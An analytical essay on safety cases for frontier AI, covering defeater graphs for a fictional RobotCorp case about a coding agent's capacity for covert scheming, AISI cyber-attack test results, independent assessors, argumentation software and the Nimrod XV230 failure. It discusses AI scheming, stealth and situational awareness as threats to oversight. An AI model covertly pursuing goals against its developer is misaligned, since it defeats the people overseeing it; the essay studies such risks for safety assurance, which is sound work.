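The case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concerns a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

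One branch of the case adapts an argument that Google DeepMind published about its internal use of its own models. The argument is that the model is incapable of harmful scheming, which RobotCorp defines as intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the company's intentions. DeepMind's argument concerned "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than a billion dollars of damage. Even if every step of it is sound, a claim about harm on that scale can't support RobotCorp's much stricter claim.

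The team found defeaters by checking the logic, collecting objections to the Google DeepMind case and brainstorming. It also looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. None of the four candidates in the inherited argument qualified. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

The table gives each defeater's target, status and severity. Eleven concern the inability branch, four concern controls and three are structural, meaning they concern the framing of the case. Only one of the eighteen is closed. The rest have statuses such as "Open", "Open, acknowledged" and "Addressed, unresolved", which don't show whether anyone has replied or whether the reply was any good.

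By this point, RobotCorp had changed the question the case addresses to whether to keep funding the safety work. So many open defeaters would be alarming in a case for deployment, but here the table is useful as a list of the remaining work.

#### The target without a derivation

The sixteenth defeater, which is open and has moderate severity, is that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence the claim deserves. These are two separate objections. Without a derivation, it is unclear whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is low enough, but the claim could be true even if that risk is too high. The lack of a confidence assessment does bear on whether the claim is true, and testing such a small probability also raises statistical problems.

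The 1 in 10,000 figure also causes a problem when the case divides it among sources of harm. The case allows half for human malice and splits the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, so scheming gets 1 in 40,000. Scheming could cause harm through the product code or through the company's own systems. The case doesn't divide the scheming allowance between these two routes, yet it claims a risk below 1 in 40,000 for product code alone. If product code used up that allowance, nothing would be left for the company's own systems. None of the eighteen entries mentions this.

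#### Five defeaters as a graph

Take defeaters 6, 13, 14, 15 and 16, in the order of the table:

- **d6**: the case doesn't define "basic situational awareness" precisely enough to test it.
- **d13**: the claims about stealth and situational awareness both rest on the same method of proxy testing.
- **d14**: the stealth results aren't robust, because the human baselines are noisy and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks.
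- **d15**: tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed agent more stealth than the tested model had.
- **d16**: the 1-in-10,000 target has no derivation.

We label the claims they attack as follows. NEED is the claim that causing unacceptable harm by scheming requires both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. STEALTH is the claim that the model lacks the first ability, AWARE that it lacks the second, and LACK that it doesn't have both. INABILITY is the conclusion that the agent can't sabotage the product code by scheming, and RISK is the case's top claim. d16 needs a claim above the top one, as did the disputed definition of "serious" in the cyberattack case, so we add TARGET, "a 1-in-10,000 risk is low enough", and DEPLOY, "the agent is safe enough to deploy", to the graph. RobotCorp hasn't yet filled in the evidence for STEALTH and AWARE, so we assume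 that it uses Google DeepMind's test results, as the case suggests.

In the diagram, `-->` and `v` mark support, and an `x` marks the target of an attack. The "not established" nodes are hidden.

```
d14, d15 --x STEALTH --+
                       +--or--> LACK x-- d13
             AWARE ----+          |
                                  v
d6 --x NEED ----------------> INABILITY
                                  |
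                                  v
other safeguards -------------> RISK
                                  |
                                  v
d16 --x TARGET -------------> DEPLOY
```

The table records no replies to the five defeaters, so all five are in. They put STEALTH, LACK, NEED and TARGET out, which puts INABILITY and DEPLOY out as well. DEPLOY needs TARGET, so it is out whatever the label of RISK. The graph has no cycles, so every standard semantics gives this result. AWARE is in only because the selection leaves out two other defeaters that target it.

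Anyone reading the table would expect the inability branch to fail, so the graph is more useful for working out what it would take to repair it. The table rates d13 and d15 as high in severity, and d6 and d14 as moderate. A team that answered only the two high-severity defeaters would still have INABILITY out, because d6 alone defeats NEED. If AWARE stands, the team doesn't need to answer d14 or d15, since a model that lacks either ability doesn't have both. The severity column can't show these dependencies because it rates each defeater separately.

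This depends on reading "does not have both" literally. If the authors meant that the model has neither ability, LACK needs STEALTH as well as AWARE, and the team must answer all four. The diagram follows the literal reading, which is enough for the argument, but the authors should say which reading they meant.

Drawing the graph also shows that d13 is in the wrong place. If a test establishes that the model lacks situational awareness, then the model doesn't have both abilities, however its stealth was tested. The concern is that the two claims could fail together. Giving STEALTH and AWARE a shared premise, "proxy tests of this kind are reliable", would be better, because one successful attack on the method would then remove both. In that version d13 is no longer an attack, and d6 is the only one of the five that keeps INABILITY out.

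Some entries fit the graph less well. The word "might" marks d15 as an unconfirmed suspicion, so it would be fairer to let d15 attack itself, as with other uninvestigated doubts. STEALTH would then be undecided once someone had answered d14. The seventeenth defeater challenges the claim that RobotCorp has identified all the remaining risks, because using the agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. The table rates this defeater as high and lists it as unsolvable by more evidence or better arguments, so in a graph it would defeat the claim permanently. RobotCorp would do better to replace the claim with a weaker one about how thoroughly it searched for risks.

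The team plans to drop the inability branch from a future version, which would remove eleven of the eighteen defeaters. RISK would be no better supported, however, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence for the other safeguards. The number of open defeaters is therefore a poor measure of progress.

### An inability claim overtaken

RobotCorp's team expects that inability arguments will soon stop working for the most capable models. For cyberattacks, test results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest this has already happened.

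AISI tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A harder network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models' cyber safeguards were off. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs.

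If a developer filled in the 2024 template for GPT-6.2 Astra, the new evidence would be a rebutting attack on C2.1, the claim that the model wouldn't help attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The developer couldn't reply that its safeguards would have stopped the model, because C2.1 explicitly excludes them.

A better reply would target the link between the test and C2.1. AISI's network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test may have been easier than an attack on a well-run company. This undercutter has some force but probably not enough, because C2.1 covers every realistic setting and many real organisations are poorly defended. The template also starts with the easiest attacks, and a model that can compromise a hardened network can very probably help a beginner with those.

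C2.1 is therefore out, and C1.1 loses its support. C1.1 might still be true, because safeguards could keep the risk acceptable, but the developer would have to argue for it on that basis. The results don't refute a case written for an older model, since C2.1 is about one particular system.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy also shouldn't count as evidence for C2.1. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest network, so a model could fail there and still help with much simpler attacks. A failed test best supports an inability claim when the test is easier than the real task.

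### Tests at deployment or the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues object to this kind of case more generally. They argue that in safety cases for frontier AI, developers mostly infer that a model is safe to deploy from their failure to find problems when it is ready for release. Engineers instead justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one step in the argument.

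Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover decisions such as what to leave out of the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. In their own GSN example, the top goal is that a model doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards for each of two hazards, weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developer's aims).

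Goemans and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote in 2024 that a case covering every risk over a system's whole life didn't seem feasible, and offered their template as a possible building block for one. AISI, whose researchers helped write the template, also called it a proof of concept and said that a full case would include arguments about safety culture and staff training. The template does cover one activity after release, since C2.2 rests partly on watching for new kinds of attack and revising the case if any appear.

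One reason AI developers rely so heavily on tests is that design records can't show what a model is able to do in the way they can for an aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of engineering them to a specification.

This explains why safety cases have to rely more on tests, but it doesn't justify leaving out the development decisions. A developer that filtered its training data has a second reason to believe that the model lacks some dangerous knowledge, one that doesn't depend on the quality of the tests. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, which call for safety documentation before a run continues, partly meet what Feakins and colleagues want.

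An argument graph helps with this objection only if someone states the missing premise, because reviewers can only attack claims that appear in the graph. If the case includes the claim "the tests at deployment are sufficient grounds for release", a reviewer can attack it by pointing out that evidence from development is missing.

### Does writing a safety case distort reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks the problem is worse at AI companies because a company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to produce a good case, and its researchers would be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

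Greenblatt would rather companies publish risk reports. A risk report collects the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and staff interviews, and notes where the evidence is too thin to rule out a danger. It needn't conclude how high the risk is.

The strongest reason to keep safety cases, which Greenblatt himself raises, is that they put the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. A lack of evidence counts against going ahead if companies have to argue for safety, but it can seem reassuring if they only have to report evidence of risk. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases, and doubts that a bad case would provoke strong action. He suggests that developers might include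 a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

Another reply is that the format matters less than Greenblatt thinks. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog doubts that calling the document a risk report would make researchers write more about extreme dangers. Risk reports can also leave things out. Anthropic has since published a 104-page risk report, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind it, criticizes the report for omitting some catastrophic risks and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered".

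The 2025 confidence paper proposes countering confirmation bias and similar distortions with critics whose goal is the opposite of the developer's, as a trial balances defence and prosecution. Its main practical example is a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One of the people involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is encouraging, but it is a single anecdote. The comparison with a trial also assumes that the prosecution can see the evidence and that neither side appoints the judge.

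An argument graph partly answers Greenblatt's objection because it records arguments for and against safety in the same form, but it doesn't remove the pressure on the people who draw it. If they choose which objections to include, the result will look precise but reflect their bias.

### Who adds an attack and who decides that it is answered

In the 2025 paper's method, several groups can raise defeaters. The team that writes the case goes first, using checklists and asking why the case would most likely be wrong if it were wrong. Colleagues who didn't work on the case go next, followed by outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies and independent researchers. The team revises the case after each round, and objections it can't readily address become residual doubts. Outsiders can raise objections, but the method gives them no say in whether a reply is good enough.

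Lee, Zhu and colleagues instead assign building the case to developers and checking it to a government body or an accredited third party. A registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can trace later changes.

Late in 2026, two companies gave outsiders much closer access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangements resemble Greenblatt's proposal for an outside team that works inside a company without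 joining its management.

A right to publish is in effect a right to add attacks in public, which is a considerable improvement on internal review, but it doesn't include a right to keep an objection open in the company's own safety case. If publication is delayed until after a release, the objection can't affect the decision to release.

Suppose an embedded assessor had raised d6, the objection that "basic situational awareness" has no precise definition. The developer writes a definition and marks d6 "resolved" in its table. The assessor thinks the definition is so demanding that almost any model would count as lacking the ability. In the table, the dispute stays closed unless the developer reopens it. In a graph, the definition is an argument that attacks d6, and the assessor's complaint attacks the definition. If nobody answers the complaint, d6 is in again and INABILITY is out.

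Nobody has to declare an objection closed in a graph, but someone still decides which arguments to admit and the direction of each attack. A developer with sole control could refuse to admit the complaint. It could also add an attack from the definition back onto the complaint, which would change INABILITY from out to undecided. A reasonable rule would let assessors add objections without permission and let developers add replies but not delete anything. If the two sides disagree about an attack, someone employed by neither should decide and publish the reason.

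Redactions also need a rule. Greenblatt wants outside reviewers to say publicly whether a company's redactions hide key evidence of risk. With a graph, the company could hide the text of a confidential objection but leave the node and its attacks in place. Outsiders could then see that the objection existed and which claims would fail if nobody answered it, though they couldn't judge whether it was right.

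## Software for building, checking and attacking safety cases

A graph with hundreds of claims, objections and replies is too large to keep up to date by hand, so teams need software. Safety engineers draw and store their cases in editors. Argumentation researchers have written solvers, which take a graph of attacks and compute which arguments to accept. More recently, researchers have tried using large language models to propose defeaters and review cases. These programs come from separate communities, and a team that wants to combine them has to do much of the integration itself.

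### Editors

Adelard's product page *Goal structuring notation* describes ASCE as the most widely used commercial tool for GSN. Users draw the diagram, add explanatory text, and link each solution to the report it refers to. ASCE can then track changes in those reports, which is useful because a revised report may no longer support a claim.

Adelard states that its ASCE editor fully supports version 3 of GSN, including its extensions, so users should be able to draw a challenge and put a cross on whatever it defeats. But the standard leaves experts to judge how far defeat spreads through the argument, so an editor can support every symbol without computing this. ASCE does compute the effect of a defeater when users add the Clarissa plugins, which apply Bloomfield and colleagues' rules for Assurance 2.0.

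AutoFOCUS, a design tool from the German research institute fortiss, counts defeaters instead. According to fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the user enters how many defeaters the team has identified and how many it has ruled out for each goal at the bottom of a GSN diagram. The program computes the numbers for the higher goals as a weighted sum, then converts them into degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The top goal in the paper's example shows 15/29, meaning 15 of 29 defeaters have been ruled out. Ruling out more defeaters raises belief, and identifying more of them lowers uncertainty.

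In one respect this is better than Dung's labels, which accept any argument that nobody has challenged. In AutoFOCUS, a goal with no identified defeaters should come out as very uncertain. However, the count doesn't show which defeaters remain. Suppose a goal needs two equally weighted subgoals, and the team has ruled out all ten defeaters of one but not the only defeater of the other. The goal scores 10/11, but its grounded label would be out because it needs both subgoals. A team could also raise its score by splitting a defeater that is easy to rule out into five.

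According to *LLMs as Judges*, NASA's AdvoCATE generates metrics that reviewers can use to assess a safety case, and ATTEST matches the text of a case against patterns. These tools may help a reviewer find weak spots, which is a different task from working out how an objection affects the top claim.

### Argumentation solvers

A solver takes a list of arguments and a list of attacks between them, and returns either a set of arguments that can be accepted together or a yes-or-no answer about one argument. Researchers have compared solvers every two years since 2015 at the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). Wallner announced the final results of the latest competition in February 2026 (*ICCMA 2025*).

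*Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, a set of slides by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes the competition's rules. The organisers chose 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments, and gave solvers in the main track 1,200 seconds of processor time per graph. A solver's average score is its mean time, with each failure counted as 2,400 seconds.

In ICCMA's *Results and Data*, a solver called mu-toksia had the best score for sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. Its average time, including the penalty for failures, was 127 seconds, so it failed on at most 17 of the 322 graphs. It also had the best score for credulous acceptance under complete semantics, where the answers are always the same as under preferred semantics. Its average for that task was 88 seconds, so it failed on at most 11 graphs.

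#### Competition graphs and real safety cases

| Graph | Size |
|---|---|
| Five published GSN cases in *LLMs as Judges* | 24 to 76 elements |
| Industrial case for adaptive cruise control | 317 nodes |
| Industrial case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system | 506 nodes |
| The same case with a "not established" node for every premise | at most about 1,000 arguments |
| ICCMA 2025 graphs | at least 100 arguments, and usually no more than 1,000 |

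The upper figure for the competition comes from *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026), which excluded graphs with more than 1,000 arguments, leaving 270. It used ASPARTIX, a solver that turns a graph into an answer set program, to find the two extensions of a graph that differ most. Reviewers of a deadlocked safety case could use such a pair to see how far apart two defensible positions can be.

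A large industrial case is therefore about as big as a typical competition graph, and the five published GSN cases would be too small to enter. Real cases are probably also much easier to solve, because they contain few cycles, whereas the organisers look for hard graphs. *Benchmark Description KWT for ICCMA 2025* describes a program that generates graphs in which the grounded extension doesn't already settle the question. The competition also has a track for assumption-based argumentation, a rule-based system related to ASPIC+. Of the 320 problems in that track, 120 came from a generator inspired by a real application, and Apostolakis and colleagues call these "computationally simple". Computing time is unlikely to stop a safety team from using a solver.

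A team that wants grounded labels may have more trouble finding a competition solver that computes them. ICCMA dropped grounded semantics in 2021, presumably because grounded labels are too easy to compute to be worth a contest. All the yes-or-no questions in the 2025 competition were NP-hard or coNP-hard, according to the preliminary report in Cocarascu, Doutre and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Argumentation and Applications* (2025). A programmer can write the grounded procedure in a few dozen lines.

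*Design of ICCMA 2023, 5th International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, 2023) describes HARPER++ as a solver that approximates every other semantics by computing the grounded one. In the 2025 track for quick, inexact solvers, HARPER++ gave 304 correct answers about sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, while the winner gave 306. This suggests that the two cautious standards, grounded semantics and sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, rarely give different answers in practice. The evidence is weak because most of the graphs are artificial and the organisers chose the argument to ask about at random, so many of the correct answers may have been an easy "no". For credulous acceptance under complete semantics, HARPER++ gave only 225 correct answers.

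#### Answers that an auditor can check

The competition's rules on certificates may be more useful to a safety team than fast solvers. Since 2023, solvers in the main track have had to supply certificates for some of their answers. If a solver reports that an argument is credulously accepted under complete semantics, it must supply an admissible set that contains the argument. If it reports that an argument isn't sceptically accepted under preferred semantics, it can supply an admissible set that attacks the argument. Checking that a set is admissible is quick, so an auditor can confirm these answers without trusting the solver. There is no certificate for the answer that an argument is sceptically accepted, which is the one a developer would most like to show a regulator.

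Such checks matter because solvers have bugs. *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021* (Lagniez, Mailly and colleagues, 2021) reports minor bugs in two of that year's seven exact solvers. In 2025, two solvers disagreed about one problem in the track for changing graphs. Between questions in that track, the graph gains and loses arguments and attacks, much as it would in a safety review. The organisers removed the track in 2021 for lack of entrants, although they thought real applications needed it, and only mu-toksia and Scallop entered in 2025. For a graph the size of a safety case, a team can recompute the grounded labels from scratch after every change.

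Other programs build the graph from rules, so the user doesn't have to list every argument. TOAST, a web tool from the University of Dundee, and PyArg, a Python library from Utrecht University, accept ASPIC+ premises, rules and rankings. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) cites two more programs, ASPforASPIC and ANGRY. ANGRY is a grounder, a program that replaces a general rule with all its specific instances. With a grounder, a developer could write "a model that fails an easier test also fails a harder one" once and apply it to every model and pair of tests.

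### Moving a case between programs

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a common format for exchanging assurance cases called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, or SACM. In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, claims and the links between them are all "assertions", and each assertion has a declared state:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| asserted | the default |
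| needsSupport | further argument still has to come |
| assumed | the author assumes it without support |
| axiomatic | true without further argument |
| defeated | counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats it |
| asCited | takes its state from a claim elsewhere |

A separate yes-or-no property called isCounter marks a link as a counter-argument or as counter-evidence. In an example from OMG, evidence E3 has a counter-evidence link to claim G9, so the author declares G9 defeated.

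SACM's definitions contain no rule for deriving this declaration, so the author has to make it. A file could therefore contain an unanswered counter-argument against a claim that is still marked "asserted". SACM also has no "undecided" state.

#### What gets lost between GSN and SACM

Translating a GSN case into SACM can lose the objections. The translation code in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* turns goals into claims, solutions into references to documents, and strategies into notes on the reasoning behind a link. None of its rules covers challenges or defeated elements. In a case with objections, each counter-claim would become an ordinary claim with no link to its target, and the target would be marked "asserted" even if it had a cross on it in the GSN diagram. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft for version 2.4 of SACM, fixes part of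 this problem by mapping a GSN challenge to isCounter.

SCSC's rules turn a GSN justification into an axiomatic claim, and axioms in ASPIC+ can't be attacked. A converter that turned these claims into ASPIC+ axioms would therefore prevent anyone from challenging a justification. In the cyberattack case, the protected justifications could include the statement that forty failed attempts are enough to show that the model can't break into the test network.

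#### From a diagram to labels and back

Suppose a team wants grounded labels for the cyberattack case after the dissent report. There are two objections, about dropped connections (O1) and short attempts (O2), and one reply, that the team repeated the broken runs (R1). The team first has to settle what the GSN diagram leaves open, such as exactly what the test report shows and whether each claim needs all of its supports. Someone then types the graph into a file. ASPARTIX's format, which Lagniez and colleagues illustrate with a small example, has one statement for each argument and one for each attack:

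```
arg(e1). arg(a2). arg(c2). arg(a1). arg(c1).
arg(n_e1). arg(n_a2). arg(n_c2). arg(n_a1).
arg(o1). arg(o2). arg(r1).

att(e1,n_e1).  att(n_e1,c2).
att(a2,n_a2).  att(n_a2,c2).
att(c2,n_c2).  att(n_c2,c1).
att(a1,n_a1).  att(n_a1,c1).
att(o1,e1).    att(r1,o1).    att(o2,a1).
```

The names that start with `n_` are the "not established" nodes. This graph has no cycles, so the user can ask for a preferred extension and get the grounded one. A solver would print:

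```
[e1,a2,c2,n_a1,o2,r1]
```

The list contains only the accepted arguments, so the user has to work out which of the others are out and which are undecided. Here the other six, including A1 and C1, are all out. The competition's newer file format uses numbers instead of names, so the user would also need a list matching numbers to boxes.

The user then copies the labels back into the diagram. A1 and the objection about dropped connections each get a cross. C1 shouldn't get one because it has only lost its support, so GSN's symbol for an undeveloped goal or SACM's "needsSupport" fits better. The "not established" nodes don't appear in the diagram. If an argument came out as undecided, the user could attach a note to it, since SACM allows claims about other claims. The user repeats the whole process when someone raises a new objection.

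Of the programs described here, only the Assurance 2.0 tool can export a case to a solver. It uses the s(CASP) export that Murugesan and colleagues described, and applies the Assurance 2.0 rules instead of Dung's semantics. A converter from GSN would take fairly little programming, because every step after the team's initial decisions is mechanical. But it should ask the team for those decisions, because guessing them could produce exact labels for an argument the team did not intend.

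### Language models that look for defeaters

A solver works only with the objections it receives, and finding good objections takes time and expertise. In 2024, several groups tried to automate the search for objections with OpenAI's GPT models. Most worked with eliminative argumentation, but CoDefeater, by Usman Gohar and colleagues, doesn't depend on a particular notation.

Khakzad Shahandashti's thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (2024), asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about the rules of eliminative argumentation and found it highly proficient. The thesis then tested whether the model could generate defeaters for assurance cases, varying the amount of context and the examples in the prompts. It measured how closely the wording of the generated defeaters resembled that of known ones, and separately rated how reasonable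 they were. The similarity scores are hard to interpret because a good defeater missing from the known set could score as badly as nonsense. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*LLMs as Judges* tested models as reviewers of whole GSN cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers on demand. They applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is expressed fully enough, and whether it withstands criticism. For the last criterion, the models also had to propose defeaters.

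The researchers prompted the model with a plain instruction, a list of steps, or the steps and a worked example. They ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. One researcher rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Model | All ratings, plain instruction | All ratings, steps and example | Usefulness of criticism, steps and example |
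|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.55 |

Detailed prompts clearly helped. But the overall averages overstate how well the models did, because they include informativeness, on which the criticism scored between 1.1 and 1.3 with the most detailed prompt. The models explained their objections well, but the objections were only moderately useful.

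One of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters concerns the safety case for Baidu's self-driving software, in which two goals rely on the same operational testing logs. The defeater is that the logs may be inadequate if they don't cover both design and operation. This objection is specific, and a reviewer could check it in an afternoon. But it includes no reason to think the logs are incomplete, so in an argument graph it would only be an uninvestigated doubt.

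The models also made basic mistakes. The case for the painkiller pump has two goals labelled G3, one with evidence and one without, and Gemini reported that neither had any. All four models sometimes missed goals marked as undeveloped or failed to list every duplicate label. An ordinary program can find both every time, so teams shouldn't use language models for these checks. The models also raised false alarms about supporting documents that the researchers hadn't given them.

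When the models graded the cases, their agreement with each other was mostly no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A grade from one of these models is therefore of little use to a regulator.

These four models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, and current models would very probably write better reviews. But the study's main limitation would remain even with better models. The researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't measure how many a model found or missed, and one reader's rating of "useful" is a poor substitute for that measurement.

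### Defeater Cards

If a language model can produce a hundred objections in a minute, reviewers need a way to decide which ones to answer. Gohar and Hunter observe that several published defeaters are too vague to be useful, amounting to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." Their structured card requires whoever raises a defeater to fill in the details. They surveyed 46 papers on assurance cases and related fields, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and arranged the card's fields under six questions.

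| Question | Main fields |
|---|---|
| What? | the element it challenges, a description, the source |
| Why? | the rationale, underlying assumptions, severity |
| Who? | the expertise of the people involved, or the automated tool |
| When? | the trigger, frequency and stage of development |
| Where? | the component and operating conditions |
| How? | mitigation, its reliability and limitations, residual risk |

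Each card also has an identifier, a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. Gohar and Hunter tried the cards on a drone and on a molecular program, which encodes computation in molecules and could deliver drugs. They also published twelve more cards from seven systems. They haven't yet run a user study, so it isn't known whether the cards help reviewers.

The drone card challenges the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards in the air. The argument for the claim is that combining several sensors lets one compensate for another. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors. The drone then switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it, which happened in 15 of 100 test missions. This is a good undercutting objection because it gives a specific reason why the inference from several sensors to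 reliable detection can fail.

The card would still be hard to turn into a graph. The paper's text gives the defeater's target as claim G1.2, but the card labels it C3.2 and words it slightly differently, so a program that matched labels wouldn't find the target. The description lists two causes of the sensor disagreement, partly blocked views and radar clutter. The main mitigation is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may help with glare but does nothing about radar clutter. Two cards would be better, because one card has a single status for the whole defeater and can't show that one cause has been addressed and another hasn't.

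The other difficulty is representing replies. Gohar and Hunter want to preserve the whole exchange of challenges and rebuttals, but the card records it in the rationale and a free-text comments field. A person can follow the exchange there, but a solver can't use it because its input must specify which argument attacks which. Each card already has an identifier, so the simplest fix would be to give every reply its own card and let the field for the challenged element contain another card's identifier.

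## Past safety-case failures and what a graph would have shown

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of that inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes the safety case's faults in enough detail for a reader to ask which of them an argument graph would have exposed.

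### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a 1960s reconnaissance aircraft with a hot-air duct running through a bay beside one of its fuel tanks. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, entered the bay and ignited on the duct. His executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three stages of the design. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

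Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, called the cause "a pure tech failure". But the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* stresses that quite possibly no component failed. The duct and the valve that released the fuel both worked as designed. The fault was in how they were arranged, which is the kind of fault a safety case should find.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the finished case that didn't match the aircraft.

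| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | It ran routinely throughout flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
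| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The case also missed the refuelling hazard. The overflow valve sat just ahead of the bay, and earlier flights had shown that fuel from it could run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

#### How the review missed it

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open.

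Its customer could have discovered this by reading the reports. But the ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and the team neither read the reports carefully nor checked the work. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team went on to assess the remaining risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". During this work, in November 2004, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

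Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. Nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

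### The Nimrod case as a graph

Suppose the top claim is that all the Nimrod's hazards are acceptably managed, and that it needs a separate claim for each hazard. At the handover in 2004, no proper assessment supported the claim about H73, so in the "not established" encoding both that claim and the top claim are out. The other open hazards would have had the same effect. A manager could have seen that the top claim had failed without opening the reports, provided that someone other than BAE Systems had computed the labels.

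This works only if each hazard has its own claim. The Military Aviation Authority summarises a 2008 article on safety-case "traps" by Tim Kelly of the University of York. Kelly warned that authors can easily write that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as evidence. A graph of that argument would contain one claim and one document, and both would be labelled "in" (accepted) no matter how many entries in the log were still open.

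By 2005, even a detailed graph would have accepted the claim about H73. Suppose the "Tolerable" rating rested on the four statements in the table. A fire needs fuel and a hot surface, and a suppression system might put it out, so an author could regard each statement as a sufficient safeguard by itself:

```
Fuel leaks are very rare -------+
Duct is off during flight ------+
Insulation covers the duct -----+--or--> H73 is tolerable
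Suppression system is fitted ---+
```

All four statements were false, but the graph labels them all "in" because nothing attacks them. Mechanics could have used their records to attack the leak rate, but the other three statements would still have supported the claim that H73 was tolerable. Aircrew could have pointed out that the duct ran throughout flight. The remaining attacks would have required someone to look inside the bay. The claim is defeated only when all four attacks are in the graph. If the safety case had required all four safeguards, any one of these attacks would have been enough.

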